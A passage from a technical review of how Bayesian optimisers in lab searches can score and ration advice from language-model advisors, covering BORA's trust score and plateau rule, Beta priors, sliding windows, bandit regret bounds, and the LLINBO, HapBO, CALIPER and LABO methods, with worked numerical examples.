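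The table compares four rules that all start at 0.9. To keep the comparison simple, every failure scores 0.

| Record | Window of three | Exponential, step 0.5 | Beta(0.9, 0.1) | Beta(9, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interventions | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One failure | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Three failures | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Three failures, one success | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
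| Three failures, three successes | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

After three failures, Beta(9, 1) still gives a trust score of 0.69, while Beta(0.9, 0.1) gives 0.23, so the prior's strength matters as well as its level. Beta(9, 1) gives the prior the weight of ten interventions, about as many as a whole run contains, while BORA gives its prior the weight of one. For the first two interventions, BORA's average equals the mean of Beta(0.9, 0.1). At the third, BORA discards the prior, while the Beta distribution keeps it.

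Suppose the optimiser stops asking once trust falls below 0.5. With the weak prior, Beta(0.9, 0.1), it drops a useless advisor after one failure, whereas with Beta(9, 1) it takes nine failures, which could use up 18 to 27 of the chemist's 100 experiments. But with the weak prior, the optimiser would also drop an advisor that succeeds 60% of the time if its first attempt failed, which would happen 40% of the time.

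Unlike a plain average, a Beta distribution shows how uncertain the estimate is. Russo and colleagues compare an option that has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 with one that has succeeded twice in five. The second has a lower average but still an 18% chance of being the better option. Thompson sampling, which their tutorial explains, draws one plausible success rate at random from each option's distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. It would try the second option about 18% of the time, and less often if further results were poor. An optimiser could use the same method to keep occasionally consulting an advisor that has a short, disappointing record.

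Ordinary Beta updating, however, gives old results as much weight as new ones. After 50 interventions, one more result moves the mean by at most 0.02. *BAM* (2022) tested Thompson sampling with this kind of updating on options whose payoffs changed. The estimates became more certain even as the payoffs moved away from them, and regret was high.

Sun and Li solve this in their operator-selection program by capping α + β at C. Once the sum reaches C, the program multiplies both numbers by C/(C + 1) after each update. From then on, the mean is exactly an exponential average with a step size of 1/(C + 1), so a cap of C gives about the same memory as a window of 2C + 1 scores. But the program updates only the operator it has just used, so an advisor's record would stay unchanged until the optimiser called it again. This happens in BORA, where an advisor that has failed three times keeps a score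 of 0.38 until the next call.

Raj and Kalyani (2017), in *Taming Non-stationary Bandits*, instead shrink the success and failure counts of every option at every step, including options the learner did not use, and leave the prior unchanged. With a prior of Beta(2.7, 0.3), three failures, and counts that shrink by 10% at each step, trust is 0.45 straight after the failures, 0.67 ten steps later and 0.80 after twenty, so the optimiser will eventually try the advisor again. Russo and colleagues describe a version where old evidence fades towards a separately chosen baseline. An optimiser could therefore start an advisor at 0.9 but let its score drift back only to 0.5, since good advice becomes less likely as a search goes on.

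A score can also weight good and bad results differently. In *Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Hu, Dong and Huang (2024) score the users of a language model to decide who may see sensitive information. Their formula combines Beta-style counts with exponential decay and a sliding window, and multiplies the count of unsafe messages by an extra factor. Ignoring a bonus for consistent behaviour, a user with eight safe messages and two unsafe ones scores 0.75 if both kinds count equally and 0.56 if unsafe ones count triple. The extra weight makes sense where one bad request can do serious harm. A bad suggestion in the chemist's search usually wastes only a test, so there is less reason to weight failures more heavily.

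### What bandit theory says about drifting payoffs

Researchers have proved how well forgetting works in bandits whose payoffs change. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, studied payoffs that stay constant for a while and then jump. For an optimiser, a jump might occur when a provider replaces the language model halfway through a search. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and jump Υ times in T rounds, they recommend a window of

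2√(T ln T / Υ) rounds,

or an exponential discount of 1 − ¼√(Υ/T) per round. For 100 rounds and one jump, this gives a window of 43 rounds or a discount of 0.975, which has an effective memory of 40 rounds. With no jumps, the best window is the whole record.

With the recommended window, the expected number of wrong choices grows in proportion to √(ΥT ln T). The discounted method does slightly worse, by a factor of √(ln T). When payoffs can jump, any method's losses grow at least as fast as √T, whereas with constant payoffs the best methods' losses grow only as fast as ln T. Garivier and Moulines prove that any method with such small losses under constant payoffs must sometimes lose on the order of T/ln T or more when payoffs jump. Such a method quickly stops testing a bad option, so it is slow to notice when that option becomes good.

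Their simulation illustrates this with three options over 10,000 rounds. The first pays out 50% of the time and the second 30%. The third pays out 40% of the time, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it pays out 90%. A standard upper-confidence method, which weights all past results equally, detected the improvement quickly because it had rarely tried the third option, but it took a very long time to return to the first option after round 5,000. The versions with a window or a discount wasted much less time, with almost identical results.

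Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, allow gradual drift as well as jumps. They add up the largest change in any option's average payoff at each round and call the total V. With K options, one of their methods erases its record every

K^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3) rounds.

Its worst-case regret grows at the slowest possible rate, as does that of a sliding-window version. For two options, 100 rounds and a total change of 0.4, the formula gives 50 rounds. If an optimiser calls its advisor about once every ten steps, 50 rounds contain about five interventions, which is close to the window of six from the squared-error calculation above. Both lengths grow with the two-thirds power of the time over which a given change takes place.

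These results apply to an advisor only with some adjustments. Their windows count all rounds, including those in which the learner chose something else, so old failures expire even when the advisor is idle. This suits an optimiser, because new records become rarer whether or not it uses the advisor. BORA's window counts only interventions, so a window of three scores may span 30 experiments in one part of the search and 70 in another.

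The guarantees are of little use in a short search. With 100 rounds, one jump and a gap of 50 percentage points between two options, Garivier and Moulines's upper limit on the number of wrong choices is more than 100, which exceeds the number of choices made. *Agent57* (2020), on a system that plays Atari games, repeats the common advice that the window should be much shorter than the run. With ten interventions, such a window would contain two or three scores and be mostly noise.

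More sophisticated methods need more data. One keeps the full record until a statistical test detects a change, then starts again. In *BAM*'s experiments, a method of this kind did well with 10 options but returned to its prior too often with 50. If an advisor succeeds 30% of the time, an alarm triggered by three straight failures has about a one-in-three chance of going off in the first three interventions alone. A model of how the advisor's quality changes would make a window unnecessary, but someone running a new kind of experiment rarely has one. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) explains that with such a model, Bayesian updating discounts old evidence automatically.

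### Choosing the window and the prior

A builder can first estimate the number of interventions, N, by dividing the number of tests by the sum of the plateau length and the tests each intervention uses. This estimate is rough, and it is better to guess low because a failing advisor gets fewer calls. The squared-error formula then gives a window. To set the prior, the builder can choose how many failures in a row should bring trust below 0.5. If the prior's level is 0.9 and its strength is a whole number up to five, the strength equals that number of failures. A reasonable limit is a quarter of the expected interventions, up to a maximum of five, since an advisor that succeeds half the time has only a 3% chance of failing five times in a row.

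The table assumes that the success rate averages about 30% and changes by 0.4 in total over the run.

| Expected interventions | Window | Prior strength | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | Beta(0.9, 0.1) |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | Beta(1.8, 0.2) |
| 30 | 13 | 5 | Beta(4.5, 0.5) |
| 100 | 29 | 5 | Beta(4.5, 0.5) |

These are rough starting points. If the total change is half as large, the windows should be about 60% longer, which with five or ten interventions means keeping every score. A builder with records from similar searches can do better by setting the prior's level from the model's past success rate. In simulations by Russo and colleagues, priors that matched the options' true range of success rates led to faster learning and lower regret than a prior that treated all rates as equally likely. The prior's level still has to be high enough for the optimiser to call the advisor at least once.

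The simplest way to combine the two choices is to keep the prior permanently and add only the scores in the window:

trust = (α + successes in the window) / (α + β + number of scores in the window).

For the chemist, who can expect about ten interventions, α is 1.8, β is 0.2 and the window is six. In the run that opened this section, trust would start at 0.90, fall to 0.60, 0.45 and 0.36, then rise to 0.47, 0.54 and 0.60. BORA's score ends the same run at 1.00, although half of the advisor's interventions failed.

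## Turning the trust score into how often advice is sought

BORA acts on its trust score by changing the plateau length, the number of steps without enough improvement that must pass before it calls the language model. After each intervention, it updates the length as follows:

new length = old length − ⌊15 × (new trust − old trust)⌋.

The half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, so 3.1 becomes 3 and −3.9 becomes −4. BORA keeps the length between zero and three times its starting value. On the hydrogen problem the length starts at 7, so it cannot exceed 21.

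The table applies the rule to the run of three failures and three successes from the start of the previous section. The last column gives the length BORA would use if it did not round.

| Trust | 15 × change in trust | Rounded down | Plateau length | Length without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | – | – | 7 | 7.0 |
| 0.64 | −3.9 | −4 | 11 | 10.9 |
| 0.55 | −1.3 | −2 | 13 | 12.2 |
| 0.38 | −2.6 | −3 | 16 | 14.8 |
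| 0.59 | 3.1 | 3 | 13 | 11.7 |
| 0.79 | 3.1 | 3 | 10 | 8.6 |
| 1.00 | 3.1 | 3 | 7 | 5.5 |

The published description is unclear about whether the count of steps restarts after an intervention. Cissé and colleagues write of consecutive steps of Bayesian optimisation, which suggests that it does, and the calculations below assume so. But their formula, taken literally, counts every step, so the steps that triggered one call would also count towards the next. New calls would then follow the three failures after only 3, 1 and 2 ordinary steps, instead of 11, 13 and 16. Anyone who implements the rule should restart the count explicitly.

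### What the rule implies

Several consequences follow from the published formulas, although Cissé and colleagues do not state them and the released code may differ in detail. Without rounding or limits, the successive changes in trust add up to the difference between the latest value and the first, so the rule reduces to

length = starting length + 15 × (0.9 − current trust).

The plateau length then depends only on the current trust score. An advisor at 0.59 gets the same length whether its trust has just risen from 0.38 or fallen from 0.79.

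Rounding down breaks this, and the error always leads to less advice. If trust falls by 0.02, the product is −0.3, which rounds to −1 and lengthens the plateau by a step. If trust then rises by 0.02, the product is 0.3, which rounds to zero and leaves the plateau unchanged. Any fall lengthens the plateau by at least one step, while a rise must reach 0.067 to shorten it by one. If the discarded fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding adds about half a step per intervention, or five steps over ten interventions. In the table, it has added 1.5 steps by the end.

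Rounding also prevents an advisor with a perfect record from being consulted more often. Its trust rises from 0.90 to 0.95, 0.97 and 1.00, but the three products are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5, which all round to zero, so the plateau length stays at 7. Even without rounding, the length would fall only to 5.5, so on the hydrogen problem BORA can never bring it near its lower limit of zero. The trust score there serves almost entirely to make interventions less frequent, and this effect is not very strong. If a search never leaves its plateau and each intervention takes two tests, 100 tests allow about 11 interventions at the starting length and about five at the lowest trust score possible for a non-negative objective.

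The limit on advice may matter more as language models improve. Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, ran the hydrogen search with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, choosing one experiment at a time. On its own, o3 found the best possible mixture within 150 experiments in 15 of 20 runs. BORA with o3 as its advisor found it in two, and Bayesian optimisation alone in none. An advisor that good should have chosen most of the experiments, but the published rule doesn't allow that. The limit probably explains only part of the gap between o3 and BORA, since BORA also stops calling the model when average uncertainty is low.

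The starting length has more influence than trust does. Cissé and colleagues tried starting lengths of 2, 8 and 32 on a fifteen-variable test function. With 2, BORA behaved more like the language model alone, and with 32 more like ordinary Bayesian optimisation. This fits the formula, in which trust can change the length by at most 15 steps whatever the starting value. With a starting length of 32, a budget of 105 tests allows two or three calls to the advisor, however well it does.

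On small problems, the limits can make BORA consult an advisor that has failed half the time more often than one that has always succeeded. With two variables, the required plateau length starts at 3 and cannot exceed 9. In the run from the table, it would go 3, 7, 9, 9, 6, 3, 0, because the upper limit cancels part of the penalty for the failures while the successes count in full. At 0, BORA calls the model without waiting for a plateau. An advisor that succeeded every time would still be at 3.

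If the optimiser calculates the length directly from the current trust score and rounds only once, the drift disappears, and equal trust scores always give equal lengths, even after the length has hit a limit. For the run in the table, the lengths would be 7, 11, 12, 15, 12, 9 and 6. Trust would still mainly make requests for advice less frequent, and the starting length would still have more influence than trust. A builder who wants trust to work in both directions also needs to choose a new minimum and maximum length. For example, a length of 1 + 20 × (1 − trust) ranges from 1 when trust is 1 to 21 when trust is 0.

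### Why low trust can last too long

When trust falls, the optimiser requests advice less often, so it collects less evidence about the advisor. If the advisor then improves, the optimiser takes longer to detect this. After the three failures in the table, the plateau length is 16. Even if every later intervention succeeds, BORA runs 16, 13 and 10 ordinary steps before the next three, which bring trust back to 1.00. That is 39 steps, compared with 21 if the length were constant at 7. The 18 extra steps are tolerable, but a rule that lets the frequency of advice fall close to zero could never detect the improvement.

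Advisors sometimes improve partway through a search. In the supplement to their 2026 study, Cissé and colleagues describe a run in which they gave o3 misleading hypotheses at the start and replaced them with better ones at experiment 39. The model then found the best possible mixture. In another run, o3 proposed 42 experiments in a row, from the 57th to the 98th, without beating its earlier best of 25.54 micromoles an hour. It then began to improve again and reached the maximum of 28.37 at experiment 150. Two longer runs reached the maximum only at experiments 323 and 339, also after long plateaus.

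Those runs do not show that an optimiser should keep consulting every failing advisor. Cissé and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and nobody knows what ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have found from the same position. The model also chose every experiment itself, so it had far more attempts than BORA would have allowed. But BORA's trust score would have been as low after three of those 42 failures as after all of them, and would not have indicated that a recovery was possible.

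The simplest remedy is a minimum rate of trials, such as calling the advisor at least once every 20 steps, whatever its record. A fixed maximum wait is better than a 5% chance at each step, which has the same average but leaves a 36% chance of no trial in any given 20 steps. BORA's upper limit on the plateau length does not guarantee trials, because the uncertainty threshold can override it. The supplement proves that BORA eventually becomes ordinary Bayesian optimisation if the Gaussian process keeps fixed settings and the ordinary steps continue, because average uncertainty then falls below the lower threshold for good. The calls stop at that point even if trust is 1.00. For an advisor to have a real chance of recovering, the minimum rate has to apply regardless of uncertainty.

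A second possibility is to let trust drift back towards its prior while the advisor is idle. How much this helps depends on the rule that turns trust into reliance. Suppose trust is 0.38 after three failures and closes 5% of its gap to 0.9 at each step, and the optimiser continually recalculates the plateau length. The next call then comes after 12 steps instead of 15. If trust drifts only towards 0.5, the call comes after 14. In BORA's formula, the plateau length changes too little with trust for a modest drift to make much difference. BORA also updates the length only after an intervention, so unless that were changed too, adding drift would have no effect until after the next call.

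A known change, such as a new model version, a corrected experiment card or a new set of hypotheses from the chemist, is a good reason for the optimiser to reset trust to its prior at once instead of waiting for drift.

The most interesting remedy is to score the advisor without acting on its advice. Chen, Ban and Fu (2026), in *CALIPER*, do this for searches over a fixed list of candidates, such as 100 molecules. Before the search, a language model plays several expert roles, and in each role it predicts how every molecule will perform on each objective. Whenever the optimiser tests a molecule, for whatever reason, it compares the result with the stored predictions. Each role has a separate reputation for each objective. Writing e for the prediction error divided by the typical scale of the results, the reward is

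0.5 − 0.5e², but never less than −2.

An exact prediction adds 0.5 to the reputation, an error of one scale unit adds nothing, and larger errors reduce it. The existing reputation also shrinks by 1.5% at each test, so half of it is gone after about 46 tests.

Here, every test the optimiser runs also tests the advisor, so evidence about the advisor keeps accumulating even when its reputation is low. On three sets of molecules, adjusting the strength of the advisor's predictions to its reputation improved or matched the results of a strong ordinary optimiser, while predictions of fixed strength helped on some sets and hurt on others.

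Chen and colleagues' method measures something different from BORA's score, however. A model may predict the properties of ordinary molecules accurately but be unable to identify the best one, or it may predict values poorly but suggest a good new ingredient. The optimiser also chooses which predictions to check, so it may never test an advisor's most unusual idea. Because the predictions were made before the search, new calls to the model are needed to find out whether it has learned from the results since.

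For a search like the chemist's, with too many mixtures to list, the optimiser could instead ask for suggestions, store them and check them later against the Gaussian process, refitted after further tests. If the refitted model puts an old suggestion at 12 with a standard deviation of 1 when the best result so far is 18, the advice would almost certainly have failed. This check uses a call to the language model but no experiment, and it works only where later tests happen to fall near the suggestion.

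### Other ways to act on trust

Instead of waiting for a plateau, an optimiser can use the trust score as the probability of following the advisor at each step. With a score of 0.4, it would follow the advisor on about four steps in ten, picked at random, and choose the other tests itself. Like the coin toss suggested earlier for checking scores, this random choice also allows a fair comparison between the advisor's choices and the optimiser's own.

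*Tree-Structured Synergy of Large Language Models and Bayesian Optimization for Efficient CASH* (2026) uses a probability in this way to choose machine-learning algorithms and their settings, but it scores the statistical model behind Bayesian optimisation instead of the language model. After every few results (five, for example), the system hides part of its data and checks how well the statistical model ranks the hidden settings. It measures this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It then sets the probability of using Bayesian optimisation to (τ + 1)/2, which, ignoring ties, is the share of pairs in the right order. If the statistical model orders 70% of pairs correctly, Bayesian optimisation chooses the next test with probability 0.70 and the language model with probability 0.30. The probability of using Bayesian optimisation starts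 at a small minimum, such as 0.05, and never drops below it.

Every result improves this estimate, whichever model proposed the test, so the design avoids the feedback loop. Its obvious gap is that it ignores the language model's own performance, so a bad advisor still proposes most of the tests until the statistical model has learned something. The scale also favors the statistical model, which would propose half the tests even if it ranked settings at random.

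A laboratory that runs experiments in batches can divide each batch between the advisor and the optimiser according to the trust score. With ten vials and a score of 0.4, the advisor chooses the contents of four and the optimiser the other six. Both work from the same data and are measured against the same best result so far, so their results are much easier to compare than those of interventions spread across a search. Keeping at least one vial for each would also provide the minimum rate of trials. *HapBO* (Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato, 2026) describes two systems in its related-work survey that divide effort in a similar way. HypBO splits it between regions that experts favour and the full space, while PriorBand adjusts how many of its samples come from the expert's prior beliefs.

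HapBO itself puts a weight on the advisor's preferred region. Before the search, a language model describes where good settings are likely to be, and a program converts the description into a number π between 0 and 1 for every point. The optimiser multiplies its acquisition function by

(1 − α) + απ,

where α is the trust in the advice. Take two candidates with expected improvements of 0.54 and 0.76, and suppose that only the first lies in the region the advisor prefers, with π = 1 there and 0 elsewhere. At α = 0.2, the second candidate's value shrinks to 0.61 and it still wins. At α = 0.4, it shrinks to 0.46 and the optimiser tests the first. The switch happens at about 0.29.

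In HapBO, α depends partly on the model's stated confidence and stays fixed during the search, but an optimiser could replace it with a running trust score. That score should count only the tests where the weight changed the optimiser's choice, since the optimiser would have run the others anyway. Giroux and colleagues cap α at 0.9, so advice can reduce a candidate's value by at most 90% and never rules out a region. They prove that, with exact measurements and a Gaussian process with fixed settings, even hostile advice doesn't change the rate at which regret shrinks and multiplies the bound on regret by at most ten.

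Experiments by Giroux and colleagues raise some doubt about how much an adaptive weight would add. On 40 tuning tasks of 16 tests each, good advice reduced the final regret by about 55% at every value of α from 0.1 to 0.9. With misleading advice, regret rose as α rose. A small α therefore gave nearly all the benefit with much less risk, and adjusting it with a trust score could have improved the results only slightly. This is probably because many candidates have similar expected improvements early in a search, so a slight preference is enough to decide between them. Giroux and colleagues expect that a larger α may help more on other problems.

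A weight affects every choice, which is a disadvantage compared with calling the advisor only occasionally. When Giroux and colleagues gave several methods the same hostile description of the 40 tasks, HapBO recovered better than every other advice-based method except BORA. With only 16 tests, BORA had time for very few interventions, so its recovery may be due more to how rarely it calls the advisor than to its trust score.

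The last option is a cut-off, below which the optimiser ignores the advisor. With a cut-off of 0.5, the optimiser would stop using the advisor in the table after its third failure, when trust is 0.38, and the three successes that followed would never happen. A hard cut-off therefore needs one of the remedies above more than any other rule does. It also makes reliance switch on and off when trust moves back and forth across the threshold. Two thresholds reduce this switching, for example if the optimiser stops using the advisor at 0.4 and resumes at 0.6, as long as trust can still rise while the advisor is idle.

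Chen and colleagues use a softer version. Their optimiser repeatedly compares how probable the results so far would have been under a Gaussian process that used the model's predictions and under one that dropped them, and it reduces the predictions' weight if dropping them fits better. With few results, it tends to use the predictions at face value, without the model's stated confidence. The weight then falls slowly, even when the evidence against the predictions is strong. Suppose that dropping them makes each result 1.65 times as probable on average, and that stated confidence makes no difference. After eight results the evidence favours dropping them by about 55 to 1, but the formula reduces their weight by only 36%. The formula averages the evidence per result instead of adding it up, so the reduction would never exceed 44%, however many results came in. A builder who wants a real cut-off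 should add up the evidence instead.

### Costly calls and costly tests

The best rule depends largely on whether calls to the model or tests of its suggestions cost more. The table compares the rules over 100 tests, assuming that the search stays on a plateau, uncertainty is high enough for BORA to call its model, and each BORA intervention takes two tests. "Tests" here means tests that the advisor chooses outright.

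| Rule | At a trust of 0.9 | At a trust of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau length, as in BORA without rounding | 11 calls, 22 tests | 6 calls, 12 tests |
| Probability at each step | 90 calls, 90 tests | 40 calls, 40 tests |
| Share of each batch of ten | 10 calls, 90 tests | 10 calls, 40 tests |
| Weight on a region, described once | 1 call, 0 tests | 1 call, 0 tests |
| Cut-off at 0.5, otherwise advice at every step | 100 calls, 100 tests | 0 calls, 0 tests |

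Tests are the chemist's main cost. Cissé and colleagues spent about $5 on GPT-4o-mini for 60 BORA runs of 105 tests, or about eight cents a run. Reasoning models use much more computing, but the 2026 study estimates that guiding the original eight-day robot search with GPT-5 would take about 600 watt-hours a day, roughly 2% of what a fume hood uses. There is therefore little point in rationing calls. The chemist's optimiser can request advice at every step, record it, and use it to weight a region when choosing the next mixture. A low trust score should then reduce that weight but not the number of calls, which also keeps evidence about the advice coming in.

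An engineer tuning a small model that trains in a second faces a different balance. Giroux and colleagues measured LLAMBO, which consults a language model at every step both to propose settings and to predict their results. It used 79,650 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and 29 seconds per test, against 0.2 seconds for ordinary Bayesian optimisation. BORA averaged 266 tokens per test. HapBO used about 15,000 tokens, all at the start, so its total falls below BORA's after about 56 tests. A plateau rule is the better choice for short searches where each call takes a lot of time or tokens, and a single description of the promising region is better for long searches. Consulting the model with a set probability also works if the optimiser makes the random draw before the call, and dividing batches lets one call serve several tests. Storing suggestions just to score them later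 makes little sense here, unless one call can supply predictions for the whole search.

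## Choosing between a trust score, a fixed schedule and a check on each suggestion

An optimiser can set how much it relies on an advisor in three ways. It can use a trust score learned from the advisor's past results, as BORA does. It can follow a share or schedule that the builder chose before the search. Or it can check each suggestion against its Gaussian process before testing it.

The three methods use different information. A fixed schedule doesn't use the results, so noise in them can't affect it, but it can't adjust to them either. A trust score uses the advisor's record, which stays short in a search of 100 tests. A check on each suggestion uses all the information the optimiser has about the objective, but it works worst where the Gaussian process is wrong, which is also where outside advice would help most.

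### Constant reliance

The simplest fixed rule is to alternate, so that the model chooses 50 of the chemist's 100 tests and the optimiser chooses the other 50. This limits the loss if either source does badly. If the model's suggestions are worthless, the chemist ends up roughly where the optimiser alone would have been after 50 tests. If the optimiser is stuck, she still gets 50 tests from the model. Even a rule that used only the better source from the start could at most double that source's tests. A trust score would have to get part of that gain by learning from about ten noisy scores.

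Alternating is therefore a sensible default when the search is short, only the best result found matters and nobody knows which source is better. It is a poor choice when every result counts. For example, an engineer adjusting a running production line may spoil a batch with each bad setting, and with a useless advisor half the settings would be bad throughout the search. Alternating also makes poor use of an advisor whose suggestions predictably get worse, because the optimiser could follow the same number of suggestions earlier, when they are better.

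### LLINBO's three methods

*LLINBO* (Chang, Azvar and colleagues, 2025) describes one method with a preset schedule and two that check suggestions against a Gaussian process. None of the three keeps a record of how well the advice has worked.

The first method, Transient, follows the model often at the start and then less and less. At step t of a search with T tests, the optimiser tests its own candidate with probability p and otherwise tests the model's suggestion. In most of their experiments, Chang and colleagues set

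p = t²/T, up to a maximum of 1.

With 100 tests, the chance of following the model is 99% at the first step, 75% at the fifth and zero from the tenth. The model chooses about six tests on average, in addition to the starting points. The optimiser calls the model only when the random draw selects it, so this method also makes the fewest model calls of the three. A slower schedule, p = 1 − 1/t, gives the model about five tests in 100 but spreads them over the whole search.

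In the second method, Justify, the optimiser gets a suggestion from the language model at every step and rejects any that looks much worse than its own candidate. It compares the two using an upper confidence bound such as μ + 2σ. Suppose the optimiser's candidate has a prediction of 9 and a standard deviation of 3, which gives a score of 15. The language model's suggestion has a prediction of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives 11.5. The optimiser tests the suggestion only if the gap of 3.5 is smaller than a tolerance, which shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the step number. If the tolerance starts at 9, it falls to 4.5 at the second step and 3 at the third, so the optimiser accepts this suggestion at the first two steps and rejects it from the third onwards.

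Because the score includes uncertainty, the check accepts suggestions in unexplored regions more readily than slight variations on known mixtures. This counteracts language models' tendency to suggest points close to those they have already seen. But the tolerance shrinks so quickly that, after ten or twenty steps, the optimiser accepts few suggestions that score much lower than its own choice. Chang and colleagues set the starting tolerance to the Gaussian process's largest variance after the initial tests. Variance is in squared units, so a builder who copies this rule should standardise the results first, as they do.

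The third method, Constrained, uses the suggestion to change the Gaussian process, and the optimiser may then test a different point. It has four steps:

1. The optimiser draws S random values from the Gaussian process's prediction at the suggested point.
2. It keeps the values that exceed the highest predicted mean anywhere in the space.
3. For each value it keeps, it refits the Gaussian process as if it had measured that value at the suggested point.
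4. It averages the refitted models and tests the point with the highest upper confidence bound.

If no value passes the second step, the optimiser ignores the suggestion. The number of draws, S, is 10,000/t² rounded up, where t is the iteration number, so the check gets stricter over time. If a suggestion's predicted value is two standard deviations below the highest predicted mean, each draw has a 2.3% chance of passing. At least one draw is almost certain to pass at the first iteration, but the chance falls to 90% at the tenth and 9% at the fiftieth. The check barely restricts anything at the first iteration, when even a suggestion 3.5 standard deviations below that mean has a 90% chance of influencing the search.

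### What a no-harm guarantee promises

Chang and colleagues prove a no-harm guarantee for all three methods that holds for any advisor, even one that deliberately gives bad suggestions. The guarantee limits cumulative regret, the sum over all tests of the gap between the best possible value and the value measured. With high probability, this sum grows no faster than the usual limit for Bayesian optimisation without advice, apart from logarithmic factors for Constrained.

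In the proof for Transient, the objective always lies between −B and B, so no single test can fall short of the best by more than 2B. Following bad advice N times therefore adds at most 2BN to the total shortfall. The usual limit on that total grows at least as fast as √T, so the extra loss doesn't change the limit's growth rate as long as N grows no faster than √T. Alternating half and half fails this condition because N is then T/2.

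The theorem's other conditions are that the objective is as smooth as the Gaussian process assumes, the noise does not produce extreme values too often, and the optimiser uses a particular formula for how strongly it favours uncertain points. Chang and colleagues used a different formula in their experiments, so the theorem does not strictly cover those runs.

More importantly, the guarantee has almost no content for a search of 100 tests. For Transient, the full limit on cumulative regret is

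2β√(4(T + 2)γ) + 2B(N + √(½ T ln(2/δ))),

where N is the expected number of tests that follow advice, δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails, β is at least B, and γ measures how much T tests could reveal about the objective. With 100 tests, N = 6.15 and δ = 0.1, the part due to advice is about 37B. If the space has room for 100 mixtures that the Gaussian process treats as unrelated, γ is about 34 and the first part is at least 236B. But 100 tests can never lose more than 200B in total. The theorem would then permit the worst possible search, with or without advice.

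A builder can still use the proof as a guide to combining a trust score with a hard limit. The published theorem requires a schedule fixed in advance, but each followed suggestion adds a loss of at most 2B however the optimiser decides when to follow. A trust score could therefore choose which tests to give the advisor, and limiting these to 2√T, or 20 in 100, would keep the same long-run guarantee. Multiplying Justify's tolerance by a trust score between 0 and 1 would also keep it, because the tolerance could only shrink. Chang and colleagues leave it to future work to link their settings to a measure of the model's reliability.

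### How the three methods performed

Chang and colleagues first tested the methods with GPT-3.5-Turbo on six standard functions of two to six variables, with ten tests per variable. They also tuned machine-learning models with five tests per variable. The language model alone often stopped improving early. All three methods did better than ordinary Bayesian optimisation at first on almost every task, but their advantage shrank as data accumulated.

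Part of that lead came from the starting points, which the model chose for its own methods while ordinary Bayesian optimisation started at random. Some prompts also helped a great deal. For example, the description of the Ackley function mentioned a large hole at the centre, which is exactly where the function's optimum lies in the search space.

Chang and colleagues make a fairer comparison in an appendix, using GPT-5 mini, 20 tests per variable and 50 repetitions on three functions. They added a version of Bayesian optimisation that took its starting points from the model and then continued without it. This version beat random starting points on all three functions, but Transient and Constrained did better still throughout the search. Transient followed the model only about seven or eight times after the start, so a few more early suggestions helped. However, Transient used 13,000 to 24,000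 tokens per run, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 for the version that used the model only for starting points.

On its own, the newer model also did about as well as ordinary Bayesian optimisation, though its relative performance varied between functions. Justify accepted more of the model's advice on the Levy function, where the advice was useful, and less on Ackley, whereas a fixed schedule can't adjust to how useful the advice is.

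Chang and colleagues replaced the model's suggestions with random points to see what happens when the advice is worthless. Transient and Constrained kept improving and generally beat random search, while Justify was more conservative. Transient's result was almost guaranteed, because with ten tests per variable its schedule would follow only about five suggestions on these functions. Random points are also a mild test because they still explore. A model that kept proposing the same bad region would do more harm to a method that accepted its advice.

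Another experiment varied how much the prompt revealed about a tuning task. With Transient, the average improvement over the starting point fell from 5.5% with full information to 4.0% with only past results. With the two checking methods, it stayed between 5.9% and 6.5%. Checking seems to make the result depend less on the quality of the advice, but the evidence is weak because each setting had ten runs and the standard deviations were one to three percentage points.

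The only physical experiment was a 3D-printing trial, in which each print took several hours. Chang and colleagues adjusted five printer settings to reduce stringing, the thin threads of plastic that a nozzle leaves between parts of an object. Transient, with the slower schedule, reached almost zero stringing by the tenth print. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation improved but still left more stringing than Transient, and the two methods that relied on the language model alone showed no downward trend in stringing. Chang and colleagues ran each method only once, so luck could explain the ranking.

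### Methods from 2026

Three methods from 2026 use advice in other ways. LGBO is the system in *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* that raises the Gaussian process's mean in regions the model recommends. It leaves the uncertainty unchanged. The usual limit on regret depends on B₀, a measure of how far the true objective departs from what the Gaussian process expects before any tests. Misleading guidance at worst increases B₀ by a fixed amount, which at the start of a search equals the model's stated confidence and so can't exceed 1. If B₀ is 2 and the stated confidence is 0.9, the limit is calculated with 2.9. Good guidance lowers B₀ to

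B₀√(1 − a²),

where a measures how well the guidance matches the objective. With a = 0.8, B₀ falls from 2 to 1.2.

The proof covers one region that stays fixed for the whole search, but LGBO uses a new one from the model at each step. In a laboratory search for a better battery electrolyte, LGBO reached 90% of the best observed value within six rounds, while the other methods needed more than ten. When the researchers replaced the model's regions with random ones on another task, the early progress disappeared and the search spent more rounds exploring. LGBO cannot directly detect when the regions are unhelpful, because the size of the shift does not depend on the model's track record.

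LABO, by Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LABO*, goes further and lets the model's predictions stand in for some experiments. It assumes that

true result = ρ × model's prediction + discrepancy,

and fits one Gaussian process to the model's predictions and another to the discrepancy. For each candidate, it calculates the share of the total variance that comes from the discrepancy. If the share is at most 0.75, LABO records the model's prediction and skips the experiment. If the share is higher, it runs the experiment. When both sources contribute a variance of 1, the share is 0.5 and the prediction is enough. When the discrepancy contributes 4 and the prediction 1, the share is 0.8 and LABO runs the test.

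On six scientific problems, LABO beat ordinary Bayesian optimisation and three methods that use language models, using the same number of real experiments. Chen and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.60 to 0.85 on two of the problems. The table shows the results for three of these thresholds, averaged over five runs.

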